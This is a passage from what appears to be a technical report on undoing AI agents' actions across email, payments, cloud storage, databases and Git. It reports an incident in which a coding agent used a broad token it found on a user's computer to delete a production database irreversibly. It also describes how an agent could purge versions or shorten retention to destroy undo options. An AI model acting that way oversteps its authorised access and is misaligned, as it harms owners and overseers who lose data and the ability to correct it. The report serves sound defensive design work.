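| Deleting the stored copy | The sender's "Sent" folder | Ana's copy |
| Recall inside one organization | Ana's mailbox | What she has read, and any copies she forwarded outside |
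| Sending a correction | Ana's mailbox, which now has a second message | The first message, and anything she did before reading the second |

Canceling a delayed send fully undoes it, but this is possible only because someone chose to hold the message back, as with a draft that waits for a person's approval. A message that has already been delivered can be recalled when the same organization runs both mailboxes, because its server can then change the recipient's mailbox. The sender's server can't change a mailbox at another company.

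An automated undo tool could easily choose the wrong remedy for a sent email. Many mail services return an identifier for the copy in the "Sent" folder, and calling `delete_message` with that identifier succeeds. The log then contains a creation followed by a successful deletion, which looks like a complete undo, but Ana still believes the launch is on Friday. Deleting the copy also makes the mistake slightly harder to correct, because whoever writes the correction may want to check exactly what the agent told Ana.

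### Chat messages and webhooks

A chat service normally keeps one shared copy of each message, so deleting it removes it from everyone's view. But colleagues may have already read it, and the text may also be in phone notifications, email alerts or the records of other programs connected to the channel. A correction is often better than a silent deletion, since anyone who saw the original would otherwise have no reason to doubt it.

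A *webhook* is a request that one service automatically sends to another when something happens. For example, when a customer pays for an order, the shop's server sends a webhook to the warehouse's server, which replies with a success code, and a worker packs the parcel. The shop can't delete the request, but it can send another to cancel the order. This works only if the warehouse's software handles cancellations and the parcel hasn't left.

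Webhooks can also cause effects that an otherwise valid inverse doesn't undo. Creating issue 4127 and then deleting it restores the issue tracker, but the tracker may already have posted the issue's title in a chat channel and emailed the person responsible. The agent's log may not show these notifications, because an administrator set them up separately and the tracker's reply need not include them. Deleting the issue may also trigger more notifications. `delete_issue` is therefore an inverse only if the declared state excludes everything the tracker sends out.

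### An undoable email store

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an undo system for people who run mail servers. It covers incoming mail and users' mailboxes, so it can't take back mail that users have sent to other servers. A program in front of the mail server records every delivery and user command. After a mistake, the operator restores an old copy of the whole server, fixes the problem, and replays the recorded commands.

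Suppose the mistake was a badly configured spam filter. When the system replays Tuesday's mail through the corrected filter, a message that Ben read on Tuesday may disappear from his mailbox. The server's state is now correct, but Ben remembers the message. The system detects this by comparing what each command originally showed the user with what it shows during replay, usually using short hashes. If something the user saw is missing or different, the system adds a message to the mailbox with an apology and an explanation of the change. It doesn't report changes to mail that nobody had seen, since those are the purpose of the repair.

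Ben may also have acted on what he read. If he deleted a message because of its contents and the repair changes them, he might now want to keep it. The design therefore cancels the deletion during replay, notifies him, and lets him decide again.

The system treats failed deliveries with similar caution. If a configuration error makes the server reject a valid message, the sender immediately receives a notice that delivery failed and that the server will keep trying. The system holds back the final failure notice, typically for four hours. If the operator repairs the server in that time, the replay delivers the message. Once the final notice has gone out, the replay does not deliver the message, because the sender may have reacted in ways the system cannot detect, such as phoning instead or hiring someone else.

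Brown and Patterson expected users to accept such changes if the system explained them well enough, and noted that virus filters already replaced suspicious messages with explanatory notes. It seems plausible that users would accept a missing advertisement, but less plausible that they would accept a missing job offer. Their experiments measured the system's speed and storage needs, and they left user testing for later work.

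### Card payments

The right way to reverse a card payment depends on the stage it has reached. In *authorization*, the customer's bank puts a hold on the amount so the customer can't spend it elsewhere. In *capture*, the merchant claims the held amount. In *settlement*, the money moves to the merchant's account. Many online shops authorize and capture in a single call.

If a merchant places a hold on the money before capturing it, a mistaken payment can expire on its own. According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, a hold typically lasts seven days for an online card payment and two days for one in person. If the merchant doesn't capture the money in time, the hold ends and the payment's status becomes `canceled`. The merchant can also cancel the payment sooner. But according to *Place a hold for a payment*, from the payment company Mollie, a request to release a hold isn't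 guaranteed to succeed, because the customer's bank decides whether and when to release it.

Capturing too little can be hard to correct as well. If a merchant captures $7.50 of a $10.99 hold, the remaining $3.49 automatically goes back to the customer. Stripe allows only one capture for most payments, so an agent that meant to capture the full amount can't capture the difference later.

PayPal's *Refunds, Voids, and Detached Credits* explains that a *void* cancels a payment before it settles, while a *refund* sends settled money back. According to PayPal, the merchant can void a payment that is authorized or submitted for settlement, but has to refund one that is settling or settled. PayPal's *Transactions* uses "undo" for a void and "return" for a refund, which is close to the difference between an inverse and a compensation.

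The payment's stage is not in the log of the original call, so an undo tool has to look it up. Stripe's rules also differ from PayPal's. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a merchant can't cancel a payment that has succeeded, but a refund issued soon after the charge may be processed as a *reversal*. The original charge then disappears from the customer's statement, and no separate credit appears. The merchant sends the same request for a reversal as for an ordinary refund, and can retrieve the refund afterwards to see which it was.

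In WooCommerce, software for running online shops, a shop owner can choose to capture payments later. For purchases made through AI agents, the owner also has to switch on manual capture in Stripe's dashboard, according to WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide*. An owner who changes only the shop's setting may expect to have time to cancel a mistaken order before capture, but Stripe captures payments for agents' orders immediately.

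#### What a full refund leaves behind

Suppose an agent mistakenly charges a Canadian customer CA$100. Stripe's *Pricing built for businesses of all sizes* lists a fee of 2.9% plus CA$0.30 for a domestic card, which comes to CA$3.20. If the merchant had CA$1,000 in its Stripe balance, an ordinary full refund has these results:

| | Before the charge | After the charge | After the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
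| Merchant's balance | CA$1,000.00 | CA$1,096.80 | CA$996.80 |
| Customer's net payment | CA$0 | CA$100 | CA$0, once the credit arrives |
| Customer's statement | No entry | A charge | A charge and a credit |
| Merchant's records | No payment | A payment | A payment and a refund |

The merchant loses CA$3.20 because Stripe doesn't return its processing fee. The customer gets all the money back, but the credit takes about 5 to 10 business days to appear. For a foreign card that also needs a currency conversion, the listed fees add up to 5.7% plus CA$0.30, so the same refund would cost the merchant CA$6. Stripe's *Understanding fees for refunded payments* says the fee isn't returned partly because banks and card networks in many cases keep the entire upfront cost of a refunded payment.

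If the merchant's balance had started at zero, it would hold only CA$96.80 after the charge, which isn't enough to refund CA$100. Stripe would keep the refund pending until the merchant added money or received other payments.

A refund can also fail, for example because the customer has closed the account. The money may take up to 30 days to return to the merchant, who then has to find another way to pay the customer. For payment methods without built-in refunds, including bank transfers, Stripe emails the customer to ask for bank details. If the customer never answers, the refund fails.

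Compensating for a payment can also return too much money. When a payment is debited directly from a bank account, the customer may ask their bank for the money while the merchant is refunding it. If both succeed, a customer who lost CA$100 receives CA$200. An undo tool should check for a dispute before sending a refund, and check afterwards that the refund arrived.

### Instant bank transfers and blockchain payments

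A merchant can refund a card payment by sending the money back through the same payment company. If an agent sends an instant bank transfer to the wrong account, the sender can't reverse it this way because the recipient has the money. Such transfers typically arrive within seconds and are final. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient usually has to agree. If the recipient refuses or has already spent it, the sender may need to go to court. Some countries have procedures for reimbursing fraud victims, but an agent's typing error may not qualify.

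No bank can reverse a payment on a blockchain such as Bitcoin's. Many computers keep copies of a shared ledger, and whoever holds the secret key for an address can spend the money there. Before the network includes a payment in the ledger, the sender can sometimes replace it with another that pays a higher fee. After the network confirms the payment, getting the money back requires a new payment signed with the recipient's key, which is impossible if nobody has that key. The log contains the recipient's address, but that may not reveal who the recipient is.

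Some cryptocurrency transfers have been reversed, but this required much more than an API call. In 2016, an attacker took a large amount of the cryptocurrency ether from an investment fund called The DAO. Most of the Ethereum network adopted a software change that moved the money to where investors could withdraw it. Some participants refused the change and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Companies that issue digital dollars can often freeze them at a particular address, but they decide whether to do so for a mistaken payment.

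### When compensation is good enough

Requiring the earlier state to come back exactly is too strict for many calls. Shops refund payments and people delete mistaken chat messages every day, and hardly anyone cares about the small differences that remain. If an agent charges a customer CA$100 twice and refunds the second charge the same afternoon, the merchant loses a few dollars and the customer may not notice. If it posts "test" in a team channel and deletes it a minute later, almost nothing remains.

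In both cases somebody can estimate the worst outcome and accept it in advance. For example, an agent that wrongly charges 1,000 customers CA$100 each will cost the merchant about CA$3,200 in unreturned fees, and a limit on the number of charges would also limit this cost. But that figure leaves out the customers' losses. One of them may have had only CA$90 in the bank, so that the charge led to an overdraft fee and a missed rent payment, and a full refund a week later would not cover either of these.

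The harm is much harder to limit once other people act on the mistake. Suppose an agent emails a supplier to cancel an order for a rare machine part, then sends a correction an hour later. If the supplier hasn't read the first email, the correction takes a minute of somebody's time, but if the supplier has already sold the part to another customer, a factory may stand still for weeks. The arguments and the correction are the same in both cases, and the agent can't tell from its log which one happened.

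The type of operation is a poor guide to how much harm remains after compensation. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) classes a mistaken notification as "compensatable" and a completed financial settlement as "irreversible", but refunding a settled CA$100 sale may cost only CA$3.20, while a mistaken notification can stop a factory. Compensation is good enough if the people affected would accept the largest plausible remaining loss, and if it arrives before anyone does something it can't put right. Checking before the call makes more sense for a large payment to a stranger or a message that somebody will act on at once.

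#### Disclosing a secret

Deleting a message is least useful when it contains a secret. Suppose an agent posts the access key for a company's customer database on a public forum at 10:00. A colleague deletes the post at 10:20, and at 10:30 the company issues a new key and disables the old one.

Deleting the post prevents more people from finding the key there, but anyone who copied it still has it. Replacing the key is much more effective, because the database rejects the old one from 10:30. But this doesn't undo what happened in the previous half hour. Someone may have downloaded the customer list or used the old key to create a second account, which would still work after the replacement. The company therefore has to check the database's access records from 10:00 to 10:30 and close any accounts or sessions it doesn't recognize.

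This works because the key is useful only while the company's server accepts it. If the agent had posted a patient's diagnosis instead, there would be nothing to replace. Replacing an encryption key helps only partly. The company can re-encrypt its files with a new key, but someone who copied the old encrypted files can still open them with the old key.

Even a call that its caller considers read-only can disclose a secret. If an agent puts an access key into a web search, the search company receives the key and may store it in its logs. An undo tool that skipped read-only calls would never prompt anyone to replace the key.

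## Soft delete, versioning and delayed execution

A caller has to save a copy before a hard delete because the server won't keep one. Many services use soft delete instead, which hides the data but keeps it in storage. For example, a company wiki might handle `delete_page 81` by hiding page 81 and keeping its text, permissions, comments and subpages. `undelete_page 81` then restores everything under the same number, so old links work again, whereas a recreated page would get a new number. The log of the delete contains only the number 81, which is all the caller needs to undo it.

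A soft delete can be undone from its arguments alone because it is one-to-one. If page 81 is a budget on one wiki and a lunch menu on another, a soft delete leaves a hidden budget on the first and a hidden menu on the second, and the same `undelete_page 81` restores the right page on each. The arguments identify the page, and the undo works for as long as the server keeps the page's content in its history.

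### Google's rules for soft delete

*Soft delete*, number 164 in Google's published API design rules, describes three methods. A *resource* is anything the service stores, such as a page.

| Method | Effect | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| `Delete` | Marks the resource as deleted but keeps it | The marked resource |
| `Undelete` | Restores the resource | The restored resource |
| `Expunge` (optional) | Removes the resource permanently | Empty |

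`Undelete` requires only the resource's name, which is already in the log of the delete. The resource should also have a `delete_time` and a `purge_time`, when the service will remove it permanently. Since `Delete` returns the marked resource, an agent that logs replies also has the deadline for undoing the delete, as *NaSh* proposed for its "undo context". Google lets each service choose whether to purge resources after a reasonable time such as 30 days, let users set the time, or keep deleted resources indefinitely, but the service should document its choice.

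Lists leave out soft-deleted resources by default, but a request for one by name still returns it. An agent can therefore check whether page 81 is recoverable even though it no longer appears in the wiki's list.

The result of a repeated delete depends on the `allow_missing` option. Suppose Ana deletes page 81 on Monday, and an agent deletes it again on Tuesday. If the option is off, the agent's call fails with a "not found" error, and there is nothing to undo. If it is on, the call succeeds, and an undo based on the log would restore the page Ana meant to delete. The option makes the delete idempotent, so `Undelete` correctly reverses a successful call only if the page wasn't already deleted.

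While a resource is soft-deleted, nobody can create a new one with the same identifier. Google notes that this complicates programs that set up resources from a written description, because they need extra code to call `Undelete`. The restriction helps with undo, because the identifier can't be given to another resource before the deleted one is restored.

### Versioning in Amazon S3

S3, Amazon's file storage service, keeps files in *buckets* and identifies each file by a key, such as `photo.gif`. If versioning is on, S3 keeps every old version of a file and gives each version an identifier. AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* explains that versioning is off by default. Without versioning, an overwrite or a delete destroys the old content.

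The table follows one file through three calls in a bucket with versioning on. Real version identifiers are long strings, but AWS uses short numbers in its examples.

| Call | Versions afterwards, newest first | Call that undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 111111 | |
| `PUT photo.gif` | 121212, 111111 | Copy 111111 over the file, or delete version 121212 |
| `DELETE photo.gif` | Marker 4857693, 121212, 111111 | `DELETE photo.gif?versionId=4857693` |
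| `DELETE photo.gif?versionId=111111` | Marker 4857693, 121212 | None |

The plain delete in the third row leaves the file in storage and adds a *delete marker*, an empty placeholder that becomes the current version. Anyone who requests the file then gets a "not found" error. According to AWS's *Managing delete markers*, the caller undeletes the file by deleting the marker, and that request must include the marker's version identifier. S3 chooses the identifier and returns it in the reply to the plain delete, so the caller can't undo the delete from its arguments alone.

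A second plain delete adds another delete marker. If an agent loses the first reply and retries, the file has two markers, and removing only the one in the log leaves the file hidden. The agent can easily find the other marker by listing the file's versions.

AWS's *Restoring previous versions* gives two ways to undo an overwrite. Copying the old version over the file creates a third version with the old content and keeps the new version in the history. Deleting the new version makes the old one current again and restores the version list exactly, but it permanently destroys the new content. An agent should usually copy, even though deleting is closer to an exact inverse, because the new content can then be recovered if the overwrite turns out to have been right.

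The caller can delete the new version using the identifier in the reply to the PUT, but copying the old version back requires looking up its identifier in the list. If the PUT created the file and there is no old version, a plain delete hides the file again.

Versioning doesn't cover every change to a file. According to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*, changing a file's tags (labels attached to it) doesn't create a new version. The old tags are lost unless the caller read them first.

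#### Deleting and renaming whole folders

Versioning also helps undo commands that don't list the files they delete. The S3 Files service lets programs use a bucket like an ordinary folder. AWS's *Undoing Changes in S3 Files* (2026) describes a user who runs `rm -rf` on a folder of 10,000 log files. S3 Files adds a delete marker for each file, so the new markers show which files were deleted, and removing those markers restores the files. AWS provides a rollback tool that does this in bulk.

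The arguments of a rename are enough to reverse it, but reversing it that way on S3 Files creates many unnecessary copies. To rename a folder of 500 files, the service copies each file to its new key and adds a delete marker at the old one. Renaming the folder back makes another 500 copies. The rollback tool instead removes the delete markers from the 500 originals and hides the copies behind new delete markers.

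### Trash in Gmail and UNDROP in Snowflake

Gmail's API has separate methods for moving a message to the trash and deleting it permanently. `trash` takes the message's ID, and `untrash` takes the same ID and removes the message from the trash. Gmail normally deletes trashed messages after 30 days. `delete` also takes just the ID, but it removes the message immediately. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete* warns that this can't be undone and recommends `trash` instead.

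The methods also need different permissions. According to Google's *Method: users.messages.untrash*, an agent can restore messages with the `gmail.modify` permission. Permanent deletion requires full access to the mailbox, so a developer can let an agent clear out an inbox without letting it permanently delete any mail.

Snowflake is a data warehouse, a database for analyzing large amounts of data. After `DROP TABLE orders`, the command `UNDROP TABLE orders` restores the same table, and the caller can write it from the original arguments. But unlike a service that follows Google's rules, Snowflake lets people reuse the name, as in this example:

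1. An agent drops `orders`, which contains five years of sales.
2. The agent creates a new, empty table called `orders`.
3. Somebody notices and sends `UNDROP TABLE orders`. It fails because the name is taken.
4. They drop the empty table and try again. Snowflake restores the most recently dropped `orders`, which is the empty one.

They can still recover the sales by renaming the empty table and sending `UNDROP` again. They can also look up the original table's internal identifier and use it to restore the table, according to Snowflake's *UNDROP TABLE*. The similar command in Databricks, another data platform, also fails if a new table has taken the name (Kumari, 2025, *UNDROP TABLE not working when a newer table and the dropped table have the same name*).

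Snowflake keeps old rows too. Every command has a query ID, which a caller can use to copy a table as it was just before that command ran. The caller can therefore undo an `UPDATE` that sets every price to 10, although its log entry doesn't contain the old prices.

By default, Snowflake keeps old data for one day. Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel* says that Enterprise edition customers can choose 0 to 90 days for permanent tables. Databricks keeps dropped tables for seven days by default.

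Deleting a table along with its database can shorten the table's retention period. Suppose a table has a 90-day period and its database has a one-day period. Snowflake keeps the table for 90 days if an agent drops only the table, but for one day if the agent drops the whole database, and neither command contains these numbers.

### Delayed execution

A soft delete takes effect immediately. If someone soft-deletes page 81, a colleague who needs it gets an error. Delayed execution postpones the effect, so the caller can cancel the operation before it runs. This also works for messages and payments, which can't be reversed by restoring a stored copy.

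A mistaken email does no harm if it is left as a draft, but a scheduled one goes out unless somebody cancels it. Canceling may require a value from the API's response, such as the identifier Slack assigns to each scheduled message. The program should also check that the cancellation succeeded, because the request may have come too late.

Deleting an encryption key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, so some services require a waiting period. Amazon's key management service waits between 7 and 30 days, with 30 as the default. Nobody can use the key during that time, so any program that needs it fails while there is still time to cancel. Canceling leaves the key disabled, and a second call enables it again. But if somebody had disabled the key before the agent scheduled the deletion, the second call would be a mistake, and the arguments don't show whether that happened.

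A delay can also cover a whole group of changes. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, lets users collect changes to a project, review the differences and discard any they don't want. Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that none of the changes takes effect until the user deploys them.

A waiting period helps only if somebody notices the mistake before it ends. Railway waits 48 hours before deleting a project. If an agent requests a deletion at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, which may be before the people who would notice are back at work.

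### Adding undo to a cloud service

A caller can add something like soft delete to a service that lacks it. *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that does this for Amazon's cloud, where administrators create and delete virtual machines, disks and network addresses through API calls. The system runs in front of Amazon's API and adds three commands. *Checkpoint* records the current state, *rollback* returns to it, and *commit* makes the changes permanent. Until the commit, the system replaces each delete with a *pseudo-delete*, which marks the disk or machine as deleted but leaves it in place.

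The cloud can be changed only through its API, so rollback can't copy the recorded state back directly. Instead, the system uses an automated planner to find calls that lead from the current state to the checkpoint. Reversing the original calls one by one doesn't always work, because a call may have no direct opposite or one resource may depend on another. The planner also prepares alternatives in case a step fails. Practical cases needed at most 20 steps, and a 10-step plan took about 145 seconds to carry out.

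Some properties can't be restored. Starting a stopped virtual machine doesn't exactly reverse stopping it, because the machine may get a different network address. According to the patent *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System* (Wada and Weber, 2016), a user who terminates a machine can launch another from the same image, but somebody else may have taken the old machine's identifier or public name by then.

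The administrator lists the properties that an undo has to restore, and the system ignores the rest. Someone who adds web servers and then changes their mind probably doesn't care about creation times. But if other programs connect to a machine by its address, the administrator has to list the address, and the system may then report that the operation can't be undone.

Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, added a check that runs in advance:

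1. Take an operation and a state in which it can run.
2. Find every state that the operation could produce.
3. For each of these, ask the planner for a way back to the starting state.
4. If any of them has no way back, report that the operation isn't undoable.

There are infinitely many possible starting states, so the check computes a smaller set that is enough to settle the question. Weber and colleagues checked 35 operations this way, using 1,330 planning problems that took 11.0 seconds in total, or about 8 milliseconds each. The administrator can reuse the result until the list of required properties changes.

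This check is less strict than the test for an argument-only inverse because each starting state can have its own way back, and the system uses the recorded checkpoint to choose the right one. The guarantee depends on a model that includes pseudo-delete and undelete among its 35 operations and leaves out unrecoverable failures, such as a disk that breaks while the cloud is deleting it. The system also doesn't restore data inside a running machine, which Weber and colleagues left for future work.

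The pseudo-delete also protects only those who use the added system. If an agent sends a delete straight to Amazon, the disk is gone.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted the database on a *volume*, or virtual disk.

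According to Railway's version of events, written by Abdelwahab, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deleting the volume was a reasonable step. It found a token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to call `volumeDelete` with the volume's ID. Railway's dashboard already let users undo the same action for 48 hours, but the API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it.

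The call also deleted the volume's backups, or at least made them look unavailable in the dashboard. So a single call with one identifier took away both the data and the customer's usual way of restoring it.

Railway did recover the database. It keeps its own backups at another location in case of hardware failures and other disasters. But PocketOS couldn't have restored the data with an API call, so an undo tool would have been right to treat the operation as a hard delete. Another customer had lost a volume through the same call 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

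Railway then changed the API. Abdelwahab confirms that all deletes through it are now soft deletes with a 48-hour window, and that Railway also delays deleting the backups. A `volumeDelete` log entry therefore means a hard delete in early April 2026 but a soft delete in May. A list of reversible operations needs to record when somebody last checked each one.

The new window doesn't cover commands inside the database. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had dropped part of a database asked Railway for the same kind of recovery that PocketOS got. The answer was that these were "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume through Railway's API. Railway can delay the deletion of a volume, but its API can't distinguish a `DROP SCHEMA` from any other change to the data on the disk.

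### Operations before and after

The table shows where the information for an undo lies with and without each feature.

| Operation | Without the feature | With the feature | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete under Google's rules | Nowhere | Server history, using the name in the arguments | Set by each service, for example 30 days |
| S3 overwrite | Nowhere | Server history, using a version ID from the reply or a list | None, unless a rule removes old versions |
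| S3 plain delete | Nowhere | Server history, using the marker's ID from the reply or a list | None, unless a rule removes old versions |
| S3 delete that names a version | Not applicable | Nowhere | No undo |
| Removing a Gmail message | Nowhere, with `delete` | Server history, using the ID in the arguments, with `trash` | Normally 30 days |
| Snowflake `DROP TABLE` | Nowhere | Server history, using the name if nobody has reused it | 1 day by default, up to 90 with Enterprise |
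| Snowflake `UPDATE` | Nowhere | Server history, using the query ID | 1 day by default, up to 90 with Enterprise |
| Railway `volumeDelete` through the API | Nowhere | Server history | 48 hours |
| Deleting an Amazon encryption key | Nowhere | The key still exists, and the caller cancels using its ID | 7 to 30 days |
| Sending a message | No inverse once somebody reads it | Nothing has happened yet, and the caller cancels using the ID in the reply | Until the scheduled time |

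"Nowhere" applies only if the caller didn't save a copy. A caller who needs more time than the limit allows still has to export the content before it expires.

### How an agent can remove its own means of undo

Soft delete, versioning and delayed execution postpone permanent loss, but an agent with enough permissions can make it happen sooner. It can purge the content directly, for example with `Expunge` under Google's API design rules or an S3 delete that specifies a version ID. It can also shorten how long the service keeps old content, or turn the feature off.

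Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill. S3 charges for each old version of a file as a complete file, so the agent adds a rule that permanently deletes old versions after one day. Nobody notices, because the current files are still there. A week later, an employee finds that somebody overwrote the sales figures, but the rule has already deleted the version they need.

Anyone who saved the old rules can reverse the agent's change to them, but that doesn't bring back the versions S3 has already deleted. An undo tool should therefore treat a change to a retention period as potentially irreversible. If Ben notices quickly, suspending the rule may save the remaining versions.

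Snowflake has the same problem. If an agent reduces a table's retention period from ten days to one, Snowflake moves the older history to a store that customers can't query or restore from. The move happens in the background, so the history may remain available for a while, but Snowflake doesn't say for how long. If the agent sets the period to zero and then drops the table, `UNDROP` can't restore it.

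The owner of an S3 bucket with versioning can suspend it but can't return the bucket to an unversioned state. Existing versions stay, and files uploaded during the suspension get the version identifier `null`. AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets* explains that a plain delete then permanently removes the `null` version and puts a delete marker in its place. If the file also has a version from before the suspension, removing the marker restores that older version, so the undo seems to have worked even though the newer content is lost.

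#### Separating the permissions

A company can avoid most of this by not giving agents permission to purge data or change retention periods. Google added `Expunge` to its rules on April 28, 2026, and requires services to give it a separate permission from ordinary deletion. In Snowflake, an administrator can set a minimum retention period for the whole account, which overrides any shorter period set on a table, including zero.

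For S3, AWS recommends denying three permissions to anyone who doesn't need them: deleting specific versions, changing the versioning setting and changing the rules that expire old versions. A delete marker is also a version, and AWS's *DeleteObject* lists one permission for deleting any specific version, so an agent without it can hide a file with a marker but can't remove the marker to restore the file. If the agent can read old versions, it can still restore the content by copying the last one over the file, which keeps the history.

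Sometimes the owner wants a permanent deletion. If an agent uploads a customer's medical records to the wrong bucket, a plain delete leaves them in the version history, where anyone with permission to read old versions can still open them. Someone then has to purge them, but a person rather than the agent can do this, after checking that it is the right version.

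## When the computed inverse restores the wrong state

The test for an inverse assumes that the undo starts from the state just after the call. People usually notice a mistake later, and by then others may have changed the same data, so running the logged inverse may do more harm than the mistake did.

Suppose the counter is at 10 and an agent wrongly adds 5. Someone else then changes the counter, and an hour later the agent's owner sends `subtract 5`.

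| Later write | Counter before the undo | After `subtract 5` | If the agent had never added 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| `add 3` | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| `set to 0` | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| `double` | 30 | 25 | 20 |

*Selective undo* means undoing one past operation while keeping the later ones. *Baseline* defines the right result as the state that would have resulted without that operation, shown in the last column here. `subtract 5` gives this result if the later operation is another addition, but not if it is a `set` or a `double`.

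The undo still works if the inverse and the later write give the same result in either order. Let h be the later write and, as before, let s be the starting state, f(s) the state after the call and g(x) the inverse. The undo starts from h(f(s)) and should end in h(s). If g(x) and h can be swapped, running g(x) last gives the same result as running it straight after the call, which would have restored s before h turned it into h(s). Additions and subtractions can be swapped this way, but `subtract 5` and `set to 0` can't, because subtracting first ends at 0 and subtracting last ends at −5.

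Restoring a saved value is more fragile because it is itself a `set`. If the agent sets the counter from 10 to 5 and somebody then adds 3, writing back the saved 10 erases the addition, when the result should be 13.

Programs for editing shared documents have the same problem and handle it in different ways. Suppose a heading is black, Ana makes it green, Ben makes it blue, and Ana presses undo. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (2024) describes three of the behaviors below, and the last follows from the definition in *Baseline*.

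| Behavior | Heading after Ana's undo |
|---|---|
| Local undo returns to the state before Ana's own last change | Black |
| Global undo reverses the latest change by anyone | Green |
| Undo is unavailable while the latest change is someone else's | Blue |
| Selective undo does nothing, because Ben already overwrote the green | Blue |

The paper suggests that most applications chose local undo because global undo requires people to keep track of each other's changes. Local undo can still erase Ben's blue, but Ana would probably see it disappear. A program that works backwards through an agent's log also performs a local undo, and it may never check what it replaced.

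### Undoing calls to SQLite and Git

Waghmare and Sufi tested some of the recovery claims in their tool registry by running real tools, undoing the calls and comparing the states. They used six tools for SQLite and Git in 16 scenarios. They ran each scenario once with ASCII text and once with Unicode text, for 32 observations, and both texts gave the same outcome in every scenario. The databases and repositories were small and made for the study, and the scenarios targeted specific claims, so the results don't indicate how often an undo fails in practice.

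The table leaves out the two tools that only read data, as well as row updates and the tests with safeguards.

| Call | Undo | Change in between | Starting state restored? | Later work kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a table | Drop it | None | Yes | – |
| Create a table with `AUTOINCREMENT` | Drop it | None | No, an empty extra table remains | – |
| Create a table | Drop it | Someone adds a row | Yes | No |
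| Commit | Soft reset to `HEAD~1` | None | Yes | – |
| Commit that completes a merge | Soft reset to `HEAD~1` | None | No, the merge markers are missing | – |
| Commit | Soft reset to `HEAD~1` | A colleague commits | No | No |
| Unstage a fully staged file | Stage it again | None | Yes | – |
| Unstage a partly staged file | Stage it again | None | No, the staged version differs | – |

Dropping the new table exactly restored the starting state, in which the table did not exist, even when someone had since added a row to it. A test that compared only the starting and final states would count this as a success, even though the drop destroyed that person's work. A recovery test therefore has to check separately that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

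The extra table that `AUTOINCREMENT` left behind is `sqlite_sequence`. According to SQLite's documentation, the database creates it along with the first table that uses the option, and keeps the highest row number there so that it never reuses the numbers of deleted rows. If the database had already contained another `AUTOINCREMENT` table, `sqlite_sequence` would have existed too, and dropping the new table would have left nothing extra.

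#### Three ways to undo the wrong thing in Git

In Git, `HEAD~1` means the commit before the latest one. A *soft reset* to it moves the branch back by one commit without changing the files or the *staging area*, where Git holds the versions that will go into the next commit. This undoes the agent's commit if that commit is the latest. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file and the agent's mistake were both still on disk. Resetting to the fixed identifier of the commit before the agent's wouldn't have helped, since it would have removed both commits from the branch.

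Undoing the merge commit failed even though nobody else was involved. While a merge is under way, Git keeps a few marker files, one of which identifies the commit being merged in. Committing completes the merge and removes the markers. The soft reset restored the branch position, the staging area and the files, but not the markers, so Git records the next commit as an ordinary one, with no link to the other branch. Saving the markers first might have made a full undo possible, but Waghmare and Sufi tested only the documented soft reset.

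The unstaging tool removes changes from the staging area, and the obvious inverse is to stage the file again. Suppose a developer stages a corrected paragraph and then starts rewriting it. If an agent unstages the file and stages it again, the staging area will contain the unfinished rewrite instead of the corrected paragraph, because nobody saved the previously staged version.

These results depend on what Waghmare and Sufi counted as state. For Git, they included the branch position, the staging area, the files and the merge markers. If they had left out the markers, the failed merge undo would have counted as exact. They left out the *reflog*, Git's record of where a branch has pointed. If they had included it, even the ordinary undo would have failed, because a reset adds an entry to it. For SQLite, they included the tables and rows but not their layout in the database file.

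### Restoring a file that someone else has edited

Suppose a file gives a launch date and, in another paragraph, a room number. An agent changes the date from Monday to Friday, and then Ana corrects the room from 12 to 14. Restoring a copy saved before the agent's edit changes the date back to Monday, but it also undoes Ana's correction and changes the room back to 12.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo an agent's edit to a file that others may have changed since. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a *three-way merge*, works out what the agent changed and what others changed afterwards, then tries to remove only the agent's changes. They tested each method in four scenarios with four versions of the file, for 48 observations.

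| Later edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Erased the later edit | Stopped | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| On the same line | Erased the later edit | Stopped | Stopped |

All four versions of the file gave the same results. In the remaining scenario, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit.

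### Adding a condition to the inverse

An undo log should store each inverse with a condition that must still be true for the inverse to be safe. If the condition no longer holds, the undo should stop.

| Call | Inverse | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `add 5` | `subtract 5` | Nobody has set or doubled the counter since |
| Create a table | Drop it | The table is still empty |
| Commit | Soft reset by one commit | This is still the latest commit, and it didn't complete a merge |
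| Replace a file | Restore the saved copy | The file is still as the agent left it |
| Change a price from 8 to 10 | Set it back to 8 | The price is still 10 |
| Rename A to B | Rename B to A | B is still the same object, and A is free |

If the agent added rows to the new table, the undo has to remove those first. The table should then be empty, and if it isn't, the remaining rows belong to someone else.

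Waghmare and Sufi tested such conditions for the table, the commit and a changed database row. The undo stopped when the new table had a row or a colleague had made a later commit, and the later work survived. For the row, the condition can be part of the command:

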